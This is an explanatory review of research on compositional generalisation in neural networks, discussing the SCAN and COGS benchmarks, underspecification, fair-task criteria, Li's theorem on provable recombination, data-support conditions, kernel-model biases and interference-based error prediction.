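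Retraining with another random seed can reveal whether the training data leave the solution undetermined. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The paper contrasts this with structural failure, in which the training data favor the wrong solution. For example, one network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Two models trained the same way should share a defect of that kind. Under underspecification they can behave very differently, because arbitrary choices such as the random seed affect which solution each model learns.

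*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) uses 100 copies of the language model BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned with different random seeds. The copies performed similarly on data like their training data but very differently on data unlike it. In Bastings and colleagues' experiments, the "turn left" scores of the GRU with attention varied by 16.8 points above and below their average over three runs.

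Comparing runs with different random seeds, however, gives only one-sided evidence about whether the training data determine the answer. If scores vary widely, the data leave the answer open. If every run fails in the same way, the data may still leave it open, and the network may have a strong inductive bias. The 2018 networks consistently scored near zero on the add-jump split, although the training set does not determine the answer there. The memorising rule fits the same training set.

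Some researchers analyse the data without training a network. Maeda, Seiller and Oseki (2026), in *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework*, work out which COGS test sentences become admissible when certain words or structures in the training set are treated as the same. The words or structures that must be treated as the same differ across the 21 kinds of gap, and some structural templates remain unsupported. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026) describes a system that got 100% on all 18 lexical gaps in COGS and 0% on prepositional phrases in subjects, and attributes the zero to a grammatical operation that never occurs in the training data. Kim and Linzen's networks also failed on these phrases, but a Transformer trained on more kinds of noun phrase succeeded without ever seeing the missing structure,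 so the absence of an operation from the training data makes success harder but doesn't prove it impossible.

Surface details alone can also produce a score of zero. In the two COGS tests with deeper nesting, some variables have numbers that never occur in the training outputs. Wu and colleagues noted this problem, and Moisio and colleagues later called the tests practically impossible for sequence-to-sequence models because of it. A model would therefore score zero on these tests whether or not it had learned to handle the nesting.

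Rewriting the answers can remove such obstacles, but the new format must keep the meaning. Wu and colleagues point out that one proposed variable-free version of COGS cannot represent some of the original meanings, so models might score higher on it because the problem is easier.

### Perfect scores without access to earlier outputs

A high score can also have more than one explanation. Bastings and colleagues noticed that the actions in a SCAN output depend on the command but hardly on one another. A model can therefore go through the command translating one word at a time and counting repetitions, without remembering what it has written. To test this, they used the decoders described earlier, which do not receive their own previous outputs. They also built NACS, which reverses SCAN so that the model reads actions and writes a command.

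NACS is harder because an action sequence can have several correct commands. Four LTURNs in a row can be "turn around left" or "turn opposite left twice", so a model that has written "around" must not then add "twice". Bastings and colleagues counted a command as correct if SCAN's rules translate it into the given actions.

| Network with attention | SCAN, random split | NACS, random split | SCAN, "turn left" | NACS, "turn left" |
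|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 100.0% | 99.8% | 81.1% | 44.1% |
| Same, cut off from its outputs | 100.0% | 61.1% | 92.0% | 18.6% |
| GRU | 100.0% | 99.8% | 59.1% | 55.9% |
| Same, cut off from its outputs | 100.0% | 51.2% | 90.8% | 16.9% |

On SCAN's random split, the scores give no hint that two of the four networks lack something that other sequence tasks need.

Bastings and colleagues conclude that good performance on SCAN does not necessarily show strong generalisation, and that the cut-off networks do not compose in any interesting way. The second claim goes too far. A cut-off network that gets every new command right has correctly handled "after", "thrice" and "opposite" in combinations it never trained on, which is what the random split is meant to test. It is unsafe to infer from this that the network will do well on other tasks, though how unsafe depends on the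 task. Cutting the connections lowered the GRU's score by less than two BLEU points on translation between English and French, a much smaller drop than on NACS.

The same contrast appears when networks learn "jump". With 32 longer "jump" commands added to the training set, the intact GRU got 99.6% right on SCAN but 42.0% on NACS.

### Test items that are new only in form

A test can also be easier than it looks because its items are new strings that express functions already covered in training. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small Transformers to apply a sequence of functions to strings of letters, such as sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels or finding the most frequent letter. They tested the models on sequences of functions absent from training. They trained "direct" models only on final outputs, and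 "step-by-step" models also on the result of each function.

Different sequences can have the same effect. If the most frequent letter in a string is a vowel, it makes no difference whether one finds that letter before or after removing the consonants. Pruthi and colleagues call this composition equivalence. To find such sequences, they ran every pair of sequences on 1,000 strings, linked two sequences if their outputs matched at least 1% of the time, and put all linked sequences into one class. They then varied the share of test sequences whose class also had members in training. For direct models and sequences of six functions, the results were:

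| Test sequences with an equivalent in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

In every row, none of the test sequences occurred in training. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that many earlier successes of direct models may be artefacts of benchmark design, and that a test sequence should count as "unseen" only if it computes a new function.

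The 1% threshold is loose because two sequences that agree on one string in a hundred are not equivalent in any ordinary sense. Chains of such links produced only 14 classes. When Pruthi and colleagues required 95% agreement instead, accuracy was 84% with no shared classes, because many similar sequences then counted as different. The table therefore shows that direct models depend on training sequences that behave at least partly like the test sequences, but not that they depend on exact equivalents.

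A second, cleaner experiment used functions that were each a random one-to-one substitution of letters, and no two sequences of functions computed the same thing. Direct models scored zero on new sequences of every length from two to six. Adding a function that does nothing made many sequences exactly equivalent and raised the models' accuracy on new sequences of the same length to nearly perfect.

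The Transformers scored zero even though the training pairs contained enough information to work out the answers. Suppose that training includes the pairs "A then C", "D then C" and "D then B", and the test requires "A then B". One can apply "A then C" to a letter and find the second letter that "D then C" turns into the same result. Because the two uses of C cancel, D turns the second letter into whatever A turns the first into, so applying "D then B" to the second letter gives the answer for "A then B". With four-fifths of the pairs in training, such a route almost always exists. A learner that assumed fixed functions applied in order could therefore work out the answers from final outputs alone.

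Some SCAN commands are also equivalent. "Run and look" and "look after run" both give RUN LOOK, and every command with "and" has such a counterpart with "after". On the random split, at least about four in five of the test commands with "and" or "after" therefore need an action sequence that already appeared in training with another command. This does not prove that networks use the counterparts, but they are missing from training in the add-jump split, because the counterpart of a "jump" command also contains "jump" and is held out too.

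Pruthi and colleagues' other factor is module coverage, meaning how often each function occurs at each position and next to each other function. They measure the shift in positions by

D = (1/k) Σⱼ Σᵢ q(i, j) · log( q(i, j) / p(i, j) )

where k is the number of positions, and p and q are the shares of function i at position j in training and test. If two functions each take half of the test cases at a position, and training has them in a ratio of nine to one, that position contributes 0.51. At 99 to one it contributes 1.61, and if one of them never occurs there in training, the measure is infinite. Accuracy fell steadily as D rose, for direct and step-by-step models alike.

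Step-by-step models were almost perfect on test sequences as long as the training sequences, but they sometimes reached the right final answer through wrong intermediate results. This happened on the functions with many equivalences but not on the letter substitutions, where accuracy on final answers and on intermediate results matched exactly.

The same effect appeared in a pretrained model. Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to predict the output of programs from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that has several programs for each problem. Accuracy rose substantially when the fine-tuning set included other programs for the same problems as the test, and only slightly when it did not. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change this pattern, so the model was not simply linking names to answers. Programs for one problem can differ in structure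 and libraries, and Pruthi and colleagues don't claim that equivalence is the only cause.

Vision research has a related problem, because studies have used the term "compositional generalisation" for tests of very different difficulty. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 image models on objects with several attributes, such as size, shape and colour. They varied how many attributes a test object shared with its closest training example. No model succeeded when the objects shared none, and almost every model was perfect when they shared all of them. In between, accuracy mostly rose with the number shared. Earlier studies had used values from opposite ends of this range.

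Such differences help explain why benchmarks disagree about which models are better. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, ranked six kinds of model on 18 splits of four datasets and compared the rankings by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The average was 0.22. Two splits with a τ of about 0.2 order nine of the 15 pairs of models the same way and six differently. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits agreed closely. Splits of the same dataset tended to agree more than splits built on the same idea of compositionality.

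On SCAN's add-jump split, the pretrained models T5 and BART scored 95.0% and 0.4%. On COGS, they scored 82.9% and 78.6%. Some of the disagreement between the two benchmarks is probably noise, since several models score near zero on many SCAN splits and their order there means little. Even so, a single split is weak evidence that one kind of model composes better than another.

### Fair tasks

Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, propose a way to rule out insufficient data before attributing a failure to the model. They describe a task as a tree in which each node applies a function to the results of the nodes below it. Their baseline learner is given the tree and, during training, the correct result at every node. It stores each function as a table of the inputs and outputs from training. A training set is fair if this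 learner then gets everything right, which it will if the set includes every function with every input it can receive.

Their example uses logical sentences built from T (true) and F (false). The sign ¬ reverses a value, ε leaves it unchanged, and A ⇒ B is false only if A is true and B is false.

| Set | Sentence | Value of the right-hand part | Value of the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | T ⇒ εF | F | F |
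| Training | T ⇒ ¬F | T | T |
| Training | F ⇒ ¬T | F | T |
| Training | F ⇒ εT | T | T |
| Test | T ⇒ ¬T | F | F |
| Test | T ⇒ εT | T | T |
| Test | F ⇒ ¬F | T | T |
| Test | F ⇒ εF | F | T |

The four training sentences show ¬ and ε with both truth values and ⇒ with all four pairs of values. For the test sentence T ⇒ ¬T, the learner uses the third row to find that ¬T is F and the first row to find that T ⇒ F is false.

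Geiger and colleagues then built a much larger fair task in which a model must classify whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences contain words such as "every", "some", "no" and "not", and there are more than 10²⁶ possible sentence pairs. The models trained on 500,000 examples and also learned to predict the relations between corresponding phrases, which gave them the intermediate results that the baseline learner receives.

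| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word embeddings | 88.0% | 54.0% |
| Tree network, one sentence at a time | 67.0% | 53.7% |
| LSTM | 98.4% | 52.5% |
| LSTM with attention | 73.7% | 47.3% |
| Tree network, both sentences together | 99.7% | 80.2% |
| Same, with a richer composition function | 99.9% | 90.3% |

The baseline learner solves this task perfectly, so the data are sufficient for at least one learner. Doubling the size of the word vectors had almost no effect. Geiger and colleagues therefore attribute the failure to the architecture of the standard models, most of which compress each sentence separately before comparing them. This diagnosis is much better supported than one based on a low score on an arbitrary split.

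Even a fair training set determines the answer only for a learner with a particular inductive bias. The baseline learner succeeds because it is given the tree. Without the tree, the four training sentences above would fit many other functions.

Whether a split meets the criterion also depends on how we describe the values that pass up the tree. If the value of a SCAN phrase is its action sequence, the add-jump split is unfair because the table for "twice" has no entry for JUMP. But the random split is then unfair too, even though networks get nearly 100% on it, because the table for "and" would need an entry for each pair of action sequences, and a held-out command usually requires a pair that is missing. If the value is instead a general form, such as "one action", the add-jump split becomes fair because training already includes "twice" applied to that form in "walk twice".

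Moisio and colleagues object that the criterion is too strict. They note that Geiger and colleagues define a property "sufficient" for fairness but then call it a minimal requirement. If fairness required this property, it would be unfair to test any model on a sentence structure in a new role, including prepositional phrases in subjects. Moisio and colleagues argue that people understand such sentences. They give an example whose subject is a clause of more than 30 words about a hedgehog that ate a cake, and readers have almost certainly never met that exact structure as a subject.

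In 2025, Jabbar and colleagues argued that the COGS test with prepositional phrases is not well posed. Part of their evidence was that the test becomes easy if training includes some of its sentences, and that pretrained models, whose earlier training data included the structure, have no trouble with it. Moisio and colleagues reply that this shows only that the test is harder than the tests with single words.

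They are right that the criterion is sufficient but not necessary, and the letter substitutions are an example. Direct models never receive intermediate results, so the task is unfair by Geiger and colleagues' standard, yet the training data determine the answers for a learner that assumes a chain of functions. The hedgehog sentence is weaker evidence about COGS, because its readers have seen thousands of long subjects of many kinds, while a model trained on COGS has never seen a subject with a modifier.

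### People as a standard of comparison

If people can solve a task from the same examples a network was given, those examples are enough for at least one kind of learner. Showing this is the main value of Lake and colleagues' experiments with nonsense words and coloured circles, in which people did far better than recurrent networks. But people and networks learned under different conditions. People practised one function at a time, had to reproduce study items, and received corrections until they got them right or had gone through them three times. The networks received 10,000 presentations of the study instructions.

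In two further experiments, Lake and colleagues measured the inductive biases people brought to the task. In one, participants had to guess how to combine words without seeing an example of a combination, and 93.9% of their responses kept the colours in the same order as the words. In the other, 29 people gave meanings to seven instructions without seeing any examples. Seventeen of them gave each word one circle of its own colour and kept the circles in the same order as the words.

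These assumptions fit most words in the nonsense language and in SCAN, although Lake and colleagues designed neither with the assumptions in mind. The assumptions caused mistakes on words they did not fit. In 23.3% of errors on instructions with the reversing word, people joined the parts without reversing them.

A human score therefore depends on both how well people reason from examples and how well the task suits their assumptions. People can also relax those assumptions. They were less likely to assume that two words must have different meanings when they had seen counterexamples or had more colours to choose from.

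Outperforming people does not prove that a network reasons as they do. The specialised method in *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions* outperformed them on a word seen only in isolation during training, but it was built to separate a word's meaning from its role, which helps on this task.

The add-jump training set is equally consistent with a language in which the memorising rule is correct. People tested on that language would do worse because of the same assumptions that help them with SCAN. The reason to prefer the composing rule comes from outside the data. SCAN imitates English, where new verbs normally combine with "twice" as old ones do. D'Amour and colleagues point out more generally that the structure a model must capture depends on the application. Human performance is thus a sensible standard for a model that must handle human language, but a less obvious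 one for a model that must predict the output of programs.

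## Conditions under which recombination is guaranteed

The composing rule and the memorising rule fit the add-jump training set equally well, so a good fit alone cannot guarantee success on new combinations. A useful theory identifies what else is needed for that guarantee and lets a researcher predict which new combinations a trained network will get right.

### Three conditions and a small example

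Yuanpeng Li's theorem in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* treats a network as a graph of components. A component is any part that turns its inputs into an output in the same way every time, such as an embedding layer. The task has its own graph, the reference graph, which gives the right answer to every input. Every input that a component of the reference graph receives in the test must also have occurred in training, even though the test input as a whole did not.

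This is close to Geiger and colleagues' definition of a fair task, except that their baseline learner receives the correct intermediate results and a network has to find its own. Li gives three conditions under which the network's own intermediate values are good enough:

- **Structural alignment:** the network's graph has the same shape as the reference graph, with corresponding components in corresponding places.
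- **Unambiguous representation:** on the training data, one value of a node in the network never stands for two different values of the matching reference node.
- **Minimised representation:** the node in the network takes no more distinct values than the reference node does.

The theorem states that a network provably generalises compositionally if and only if it meets all three.

The proof that the conditions are sufficient works upwards through the graph. If each of a component's input values in a test example appeared in training, the reference graph guarantees that the whole tuple appeared together in some training example. Each reference value corresponds to exactly one value in the network, so the network's component received the same tuple in that training example and gives the same output as it did then. Repeating this step up to the final output shows that it matches an output that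 was correct in training.

Li's worked example is y = (x₁ XOR x₂) XOR x₃, where XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 otherwise. The data do not include the intermediate value z = x₁ XOR x₂.

| x₁x₂x₃ | z | y | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | training |
| 001 | 0 | 1 | training |
| 010 | 1 | 1 | training |
| 011 | 1 | 0 | training |
| 101 | 1 | 0 | training |
| 111 | 0 | 1 | training |
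| 100 | 1 | 1 | test |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | test |

The network first computes a node h from x₁ and x₂, and then computes the answer from h and x₃, so its structure is aligned with the task. Suppose h can take only two values. The pairs 00 and 01 must get different values, because 000 and 010 have different answers. The pair 10 can't share a value with 00, because 101 and 001 have different answers, so it must share one with 01. The network therefore gives 100 the answer it learned for 010, which is 1, and this is correct. By the same reasoning, 11 shares a value with 00, and the network answers 0 to 110.

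Now suppose that h takes four values, one for each pair. The network can still fit all six training examples. But during training, the component that computes the answer receives the values for 10 and 11 only together with x₃ = 1. Both test inputs combine one of these values with x₃ = 0, and nothing in training determines the component's output for those combinations.

Two values for h are not enough if the data don't determine what those values mean. Without 001 and 011, the four remaining answers all equal x₂, so a network with h = x₂ would fit them but get both test inputs wrong.

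Li trained the aligned network 25 times with a regularisation that adds noise to the output of h and penalises large values, which discourages keeping more values distinct than the task needs. It got both test inputs right every time. Without the aligned structure, the regularisation or the two extra training examples, the networks still learned their training data but got both test inputs wrong every time. The theorem doesn't explain why they were always wrong, since it makes no prediction when its conditions fail, and random guessing would be right half the time.

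### "Jump" without new component inputs

Li uses the theorem to explain why the method in *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions* solves the add-jump split. The method's network gives each word a role code, which directs attention, and a meaning code, which determines the action. Training compresses both codes with the same noise and penalty as in the XOR example.

The argument depends on "jump" getting the same role code as "run", "walk" and "look". To establish this, Li constructed a very compressed set of role codes, in which SCAN's 13 words share only four:

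- jump, run, walk, look, left, right, around
- turn, twice, opposite
- and, thrice
- after

A computer search confirmed that these four codes, together with word order, still distinguish all of SCAN's sentence patterns. A second search found no alternative that gives any of the verbs different role codes, fits the training data and is at least as compressed. A network that fits the training commands with the most compressed codes possible must therefore give all four verbs the same role code. "Jump twice" then produces the same attention as "run twice", the meaning code supplies JUMP both times, and every component receives only inputs that occurred in training.

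This explains a success on SCAN, but it needs assumptions beyond the theorem. Li assumes that attention settles on a single word at each step, that commands with the same role codes have outputs of the same length, and that training reaches the maximum compression. Nobody has proved that gradient descent reaches this maximum. Jiang and Bansal's Transformer version scored about four points below the 100% that the theorem guarantees, so at least one assumption probably held only approximately.

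The analysis doesn't extend to the length split because it treats the attention for each output step as a separate component, and the components for the 25th step and later are never used in training. For COGS, Li's example of a system that meets the conditions is given a grammar of the input language and a parser, so a designer may have to supply a lot.

### How much the word "necessary" means

The other half of the theorem is that a guarantee requires the three conditions. If a network gets all training and test examples right, and every component input in the test occurred in training, the network's own graph meets the definition of a reference graph. Li then compares this graph with itself. The shapes match and every value corresponds to itself, so the three conditions hold.

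A network can therefore satisfy structural alignment without having the structure a linguist would write down. Li concludes that prior knowledge of the task's hierarchy is necessary, but this proof does not establish that. It shows only that a network serves as the standard for its own alignment if it is correct on every input and its components receive no new inputs.

The guarantee depends almost entirely on the assumption that the test presents no new component inputs. Li defends this assumption by arguing that training can't distinguish a compositional solution from others that fit, and adds that "an equivalent condition" may take its place. Li's equivalents include linear models, data augmentation and pretraining. Gordon and colleagues' equivariant network seems to qualify only as an equivalent, because its guarantee for "jump twice" comes from a symmetry in its weights. If "equivalent"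 is read that broadly, the claim that the conditions are necessary restates the underdetermination argument that some inductive bias has to favour the right solution.

Li also offers a version that builds the assumption into the definition of generalisation. That version is exact, but it covers only networks whose components receive nothing new. Li verified the results in Lean, a program that checks proofs. This shows that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe a trained network. Li adds that a network without the guarantee might still generalise, since it could start out with the correct weights by luck.

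### What the training data must contain

Other theories concentrate on the data, and a restaurant menu is enough to introduce them. Suppose that each main course and each dessert has a price, and that a learner sees only the totals for some meals. If the learner knows that prices add, it can work out a meal it has never seen:

total(fish, cake) = total(fish, fruit) + total(soup, cake) − total(soup, fruit)

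Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, call the basic requirement compositional support: every value of every part in the test occurs somewhere in training. They study images of two small shapes, where the whole is a function C of the separately drawn parts,

f(z₁, z₂) = C(φ₁(z₁), φ₂(z₂))

Compositional support is not enough if the two shapes always sit in nearly the same place, because the learner never sees all of the one behind. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore add sufficient support, which requires enough variation in one part to reveal everything about the other. They prove that if both conditions hold, a model that fits the training images is right on all combinations, provided that it has the correct C built in, all the functions are smooth, and the model agrees with the true parts at one starting point.

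In one experiment, one shape stayed fixed while the other varied freely. An ordinary network had an R² of 0.95 on images like those in training and −0.50 on the full range of combinations. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always giving the average. A network with C built in scored about 0.95 on both. For SCAN, building in C would mean giving the network the rules for "twice" and "after", which SCAN's experiments test for.

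When the parts are discrete rather than continuous, compositional support may not be enough, even for a learner that knows how the parts combine. Suppose the menu pairs soup and fish only with fruit and cake, and steak and pasta only with cheese and ice cream. Raising the prices of steak and pasta by one and lowering those of cheese and ice cream by one leaves every listed total unchanged but changes the total for soup with cheese, so the listed totals don't determine it. The listed meals have to link the two groups. Schug and colleagues' connected support makes a similar demand of networks built from modules: a chain must join any two modules, and neighbours in the chain must be active together in some training task. Aligned-connectedness, a similarly named condition, concerns the shape of the training region. As restated in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative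 Models?* (2025), it requires all training points that share one part's value to form a single connected region.

Ahuja and Mansouri (2024), in *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization*, do not give the learner the combining function. They limit what the model can compute instead. Their simplest Transformer has the form

output at step i = ω( (1/i) · Σ ψ(xᵢ, xⱼ) ), summed over steps j up to i

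where ω is a single layer with an invertible activation function. If the true function has the same form, and every two positions in the training sequences jointly take all possible pairs of values, then any model with zero training error is right on new combinations and on sequences of every length. Training needs all pairs but not all triples. For a simpler architecture that just adds up a contribution from each symbol, it is enough that each position takes every single value.

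The guarantee fails without the limit on ω and ψ. A flexible enough model can match the true function on the training sequences and differ from it by a constant everywhere else. Ahuja and Mansouri point out that this proves only that a bad solution exists, not that gradient descent would reach it. They also assume unlimited training data and replace the softmax in standard Transformer attention with functions that are easier to analyse.

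The fourth condition, the coverage principle, drops the assumption about architecture and describes a learner that works by substitution. In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025), the learner treats two input fragments as interchangeable if they gave the same output in at least k shared contexts. It predicts confidently only where such substitutions turn the input into a training example, and guesses elsewhere. In the XOR example, 10 and 01 give the same answer when x₃ = 1, so a learner with k = 1 can replace 100 with 010 and answer correctly. With k = 2 it can't make this substitution, because 10 appears in only one training context.

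The same reasoning fits two results on "jump". In the original add-jump split, no other training command produces JUMP alone, so "jump" never has the same output as another fragment and the learner has nothing to substitute. When Patel and colleagues changed the meaning of "jump" to WALK, it had the same output as "walk" in the one context the two words shared, and a Transformer got almost everything right.

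| Condition | What training must contain | What the learner needs besides data | Met by the add-jump split? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional support | Every value of every part | The rule for combining parts | Yes |
| Connected support | Chains of co-occurrence that link all modules | A suitable modular design | No, if each word is a module |
| Sufficient diversity | For Transformers, all pairs of values at every two positions | A limited architecture that contains the true function | No |
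| Coverage principle | Agreement between fragments in k contexts | A habit of substituting equivalent fragments | No |

The add-jump split satisfies only compositional support, which guarantees recombination only for a learner that already has the rules. Much of the disagreement over whether the split contains "enough" evidence arises because people have different columns of the table in mind.

Even when data meet a condition like this, a standard network may not benefit. Pruthi and colleagues' letter substitutions gave plenty of evidence of this kind, yet models trained only on final outputs scored zero. They note that the coverage work concerns new data for one fixed task, whereas they tested new sequences of functions. For a chain of two functions, however, the inference has the same form.

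More recent conditions are less strict. *Learning by Analogy* (2025) describes a scene as a hierarchy, in which broad concepts such as "peacock" and "chicken" share smaller features such as a beak. A model can generalize to a new scene if, for each small feature, some training scene covers the settings of the features directly above it. Different training scenes can do this for different features. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) applies a related condition to reasoning in language models. Whenever a new prompt combines several modules, the training data must have included a value compatible with all of them, which the paper calls a local witness. Both conditions rely on a hierarchy of hidden variables that nobody can observe directly in an ordinary dataset.

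### Splitting the gap into three shifts

The conditions above are either met or not, but real datasets often fall in between. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, bound the difference between test and training error for any amount of shift. An instruction l has several parts, such as an object and a container. Let p be the training distribution, q the test distribution, z what the robot perceives, a its action, and M the largest possible loss. Then for any part i,

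gap ≤ M · ( ‖q(lᵢ) − p(lᵢ)‖ + E‖q(l₋ᵢ | lᵢ) − p(l₋ᵢ | lᵢ)‖ + E‖q(z, a | l) − p(z, a | l)‖ )

Here l₋ᵢ stands for the other parts, E is an average over training, and ‖·‖ adds up the absolute differences between two distributions, giving 0 if they are identical and 2 if they don't overlap. The three terms measure:

- marginal shift, a change in how often each value of a part occurs;
- instruction-compositional shift, a change in which values occur together;
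- context–action shift, a change in what the robot perceives and should do under a given instruction.

For example, suppose a test uses all 16 pairings of four objects and four containers equally often. If training pairs each object with one container, the middle term is 3/4 + 3 · 1/4 = 1.5. With two containers per object it is 1.0, and with all four it is 0. The gap can never exceed M, so the bound is informative only if the bracket is below 1. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with 16 such tasks, success levelled off at about eight training tasks, where the bracket is at least 1.0.

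The bound has the same weakness on the add-jump split. Let lᵢ record whether a command contains "jump". In Lake and Baroni's experiment, the word appears in 10% of training presentations and in every test command, so the marginal term alone is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. The bound therefore allows complete failure, but it would do so equally for a network that composed perfectly. The decomposition helps identify what to look for, but it predicts performance poorly.

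Its best support comes from a three-part task in which the robot puts one of four objects into one of four containers and then presses one of four buttons. With the number of training tasks fixed, success on a new task generally rose as more of its pairs (object and container, object and button, container and button) appeared in training. Training on 16 tasks that cover every pair exactly once gave 78.2% success on the other 48, compared with 78.6% overall after training on all 64. This agrees with Ahuja and Mansouri's requirement of pairs, even though the robot's network has none of the limits their proof assumes.

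Robots trained on sparse datasets often failed for another reason. Fine-tuning with one demonstration of each task raised success from 0.4% to 54.7%, far too quickly for the robot to have been learning new skills. Wang and colleagues conclude that it already had the skills but could not select the right one when given an unfamiliar instruction.

### What gradient descent prefers

None of these theories covers what a network does when its training data are consistent with more than one answer, as in the XOR runs without regularisation. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) covers this case for kernel models. A kernel model has fixed features, and training adjusts only the weights that turn them into an output. If the weights start at zero, gradient descent finds the smallest weights that fit the data. Some very wide networks behave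 almost the same way.

Lippl and Stachenfeld study inputs made of parts, with features that make two inputs more or less similar only according to how many parts they share. They prove that the model's output is a sum of one value for each part and each combination of parts that occurred in training. For an input with two parts in a new combination, the sum reduces to

f(x) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂)

The model can learn any training set because it can store a value for every training pair. But it can recombine only by addition, so it cannot make some simple inferences. Suppose the task is to decide whether two items belong to the same group, where A and C are in one group and D and F in another. The outputs for the new pairs (A, C) and (D, F) should be high, and those for (A, F) and (D, C) should be low. This is impossible because, under the formula, the first two outputs must have the same total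 as the last two.

Even when addition is the right rule, the model can get the answer wrong. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained it to add numbers from −4 to 4, using only pairs that include a zero. Part of the fit goes into values stored for particular training pairs, which are no help on new ones, so the model underestimates every new sum by the same factor:

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

S measures how strongly the features represent single parts as opposed to pairs, and p is how many numbers are paired with every number in training. The model outputs a fraction m of the correct sum. With S = 0.4 and p = 1, m is 2/3, so the model's answer to 3 + 4 is about 4.7 instead of 7. With p = 3, m rises to 0.86 and the answer to about 6. This shortfall is called a memorisation leak.

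A shortcut bias also appeared in a task where a context symbol determines which of two features gives the answer. In the hardest version, the context alone predicted two-thirds of the training answers. Depending on how it represented the inputs, a kernel model got either all or none of the new combinations right.

Convolutional networks, residual networks and Vision Transformers trained on images of digits and objects showed both problems. Their answers to new sums were compressed towards zero, though less so with larger training sets. They also did worse than chance on the hardest context task.

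The theory also gives a reason for Li's 0%. In XOR, changing any one input changes the answer. The training inputs most similar to 100 are 000 and 101, which each match it in two of three values, but both have the answer 0, while 100 has the answer 1. A model that generalises by similarity should therefore be wrong rather than undecided. The smallest-weights rule, applied to the six training examples with one feature for every single value, pair and triple, gives −1.25 for 100 and +1.25 for 110. The answers 1 and 0 are coded as +1 and −1, so both results have the wrong sign.

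Li's successful network avoids this limitation because it learns a new feature, the two-valued node, whereas kernel models by definition learn none. Neither theory settles how often ordinary training produces such features. Lippl and Stachenfeld also give no quantitative bounds for deep networks, and they leave variable-length sequences to future work, so their results do not apply directly to SCAN.

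### Predicting errors from geometry

Another approach is to inspect a trained network and forecast its errors. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, start from the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so that some of them overlap and interfere. They represent each SCAN word by the average of the network's internal states at that word, and score a command by how closely its words' directions align:

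interference = max over words i of (1/n) Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|, summed over the other words j

where n is the number of different words. They predict that commands with high interference will fail more often.

The experiments used small Transformers trained on between 4% and 80% of SCAN's commands. High interference was associated with errors in all 13 settings, and it predicted them better than word frequency or co-occurrence did in 11. But its correlations with correctness ranged from −0.04 to −0.28, so even the strongest accounts for only about 8% of the variation. The link was weaker for two-word commands, where many errors were mix-ups of "twice" and "thrice".

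To find out whether the signal came from the network or just from the data, Lu and colleagues trained 75 networks on identical commands with different random seeds. They then predicted each network's errors from its own geometry and from that of the other 74. Ranked from worst predictor to best, a network's own geometry came 42nd on average, which is slightly but detectably better than the 38th expected by chance.

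The result is compatible with Lake and Baroni's table of cosines, where "jump", the verb the network failed on, was nearly unrelated to the other verbs. Lake and Baroni compared words that can replace each other, such as "jump" and "run", which a network should represent alike, whereas Lu and colleagues compared words within one command, such as "jump" and "twice", which it should represent differently.

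*Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* comes closer to measuring the rules themselves by calculating how far a network's state for a phrase is from the state predicted by a consistent way of combining its parts. In experiments that added noise, this error accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on new SCAN combinations. The measurement requires the network's states for combined phrases, whereas Lu and colleagues' score requires only the states for single words.

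Their method is not entirely independent of the test either, because they used a tenth of the held-out commands to choose which layer to measure. They also based their conclusions only on networks with accuracy between 20% and 99%, since a ranking means little when nearly everything succeeds or fails. The near-zero scores on the add-jump split in 2018 are far below that range.
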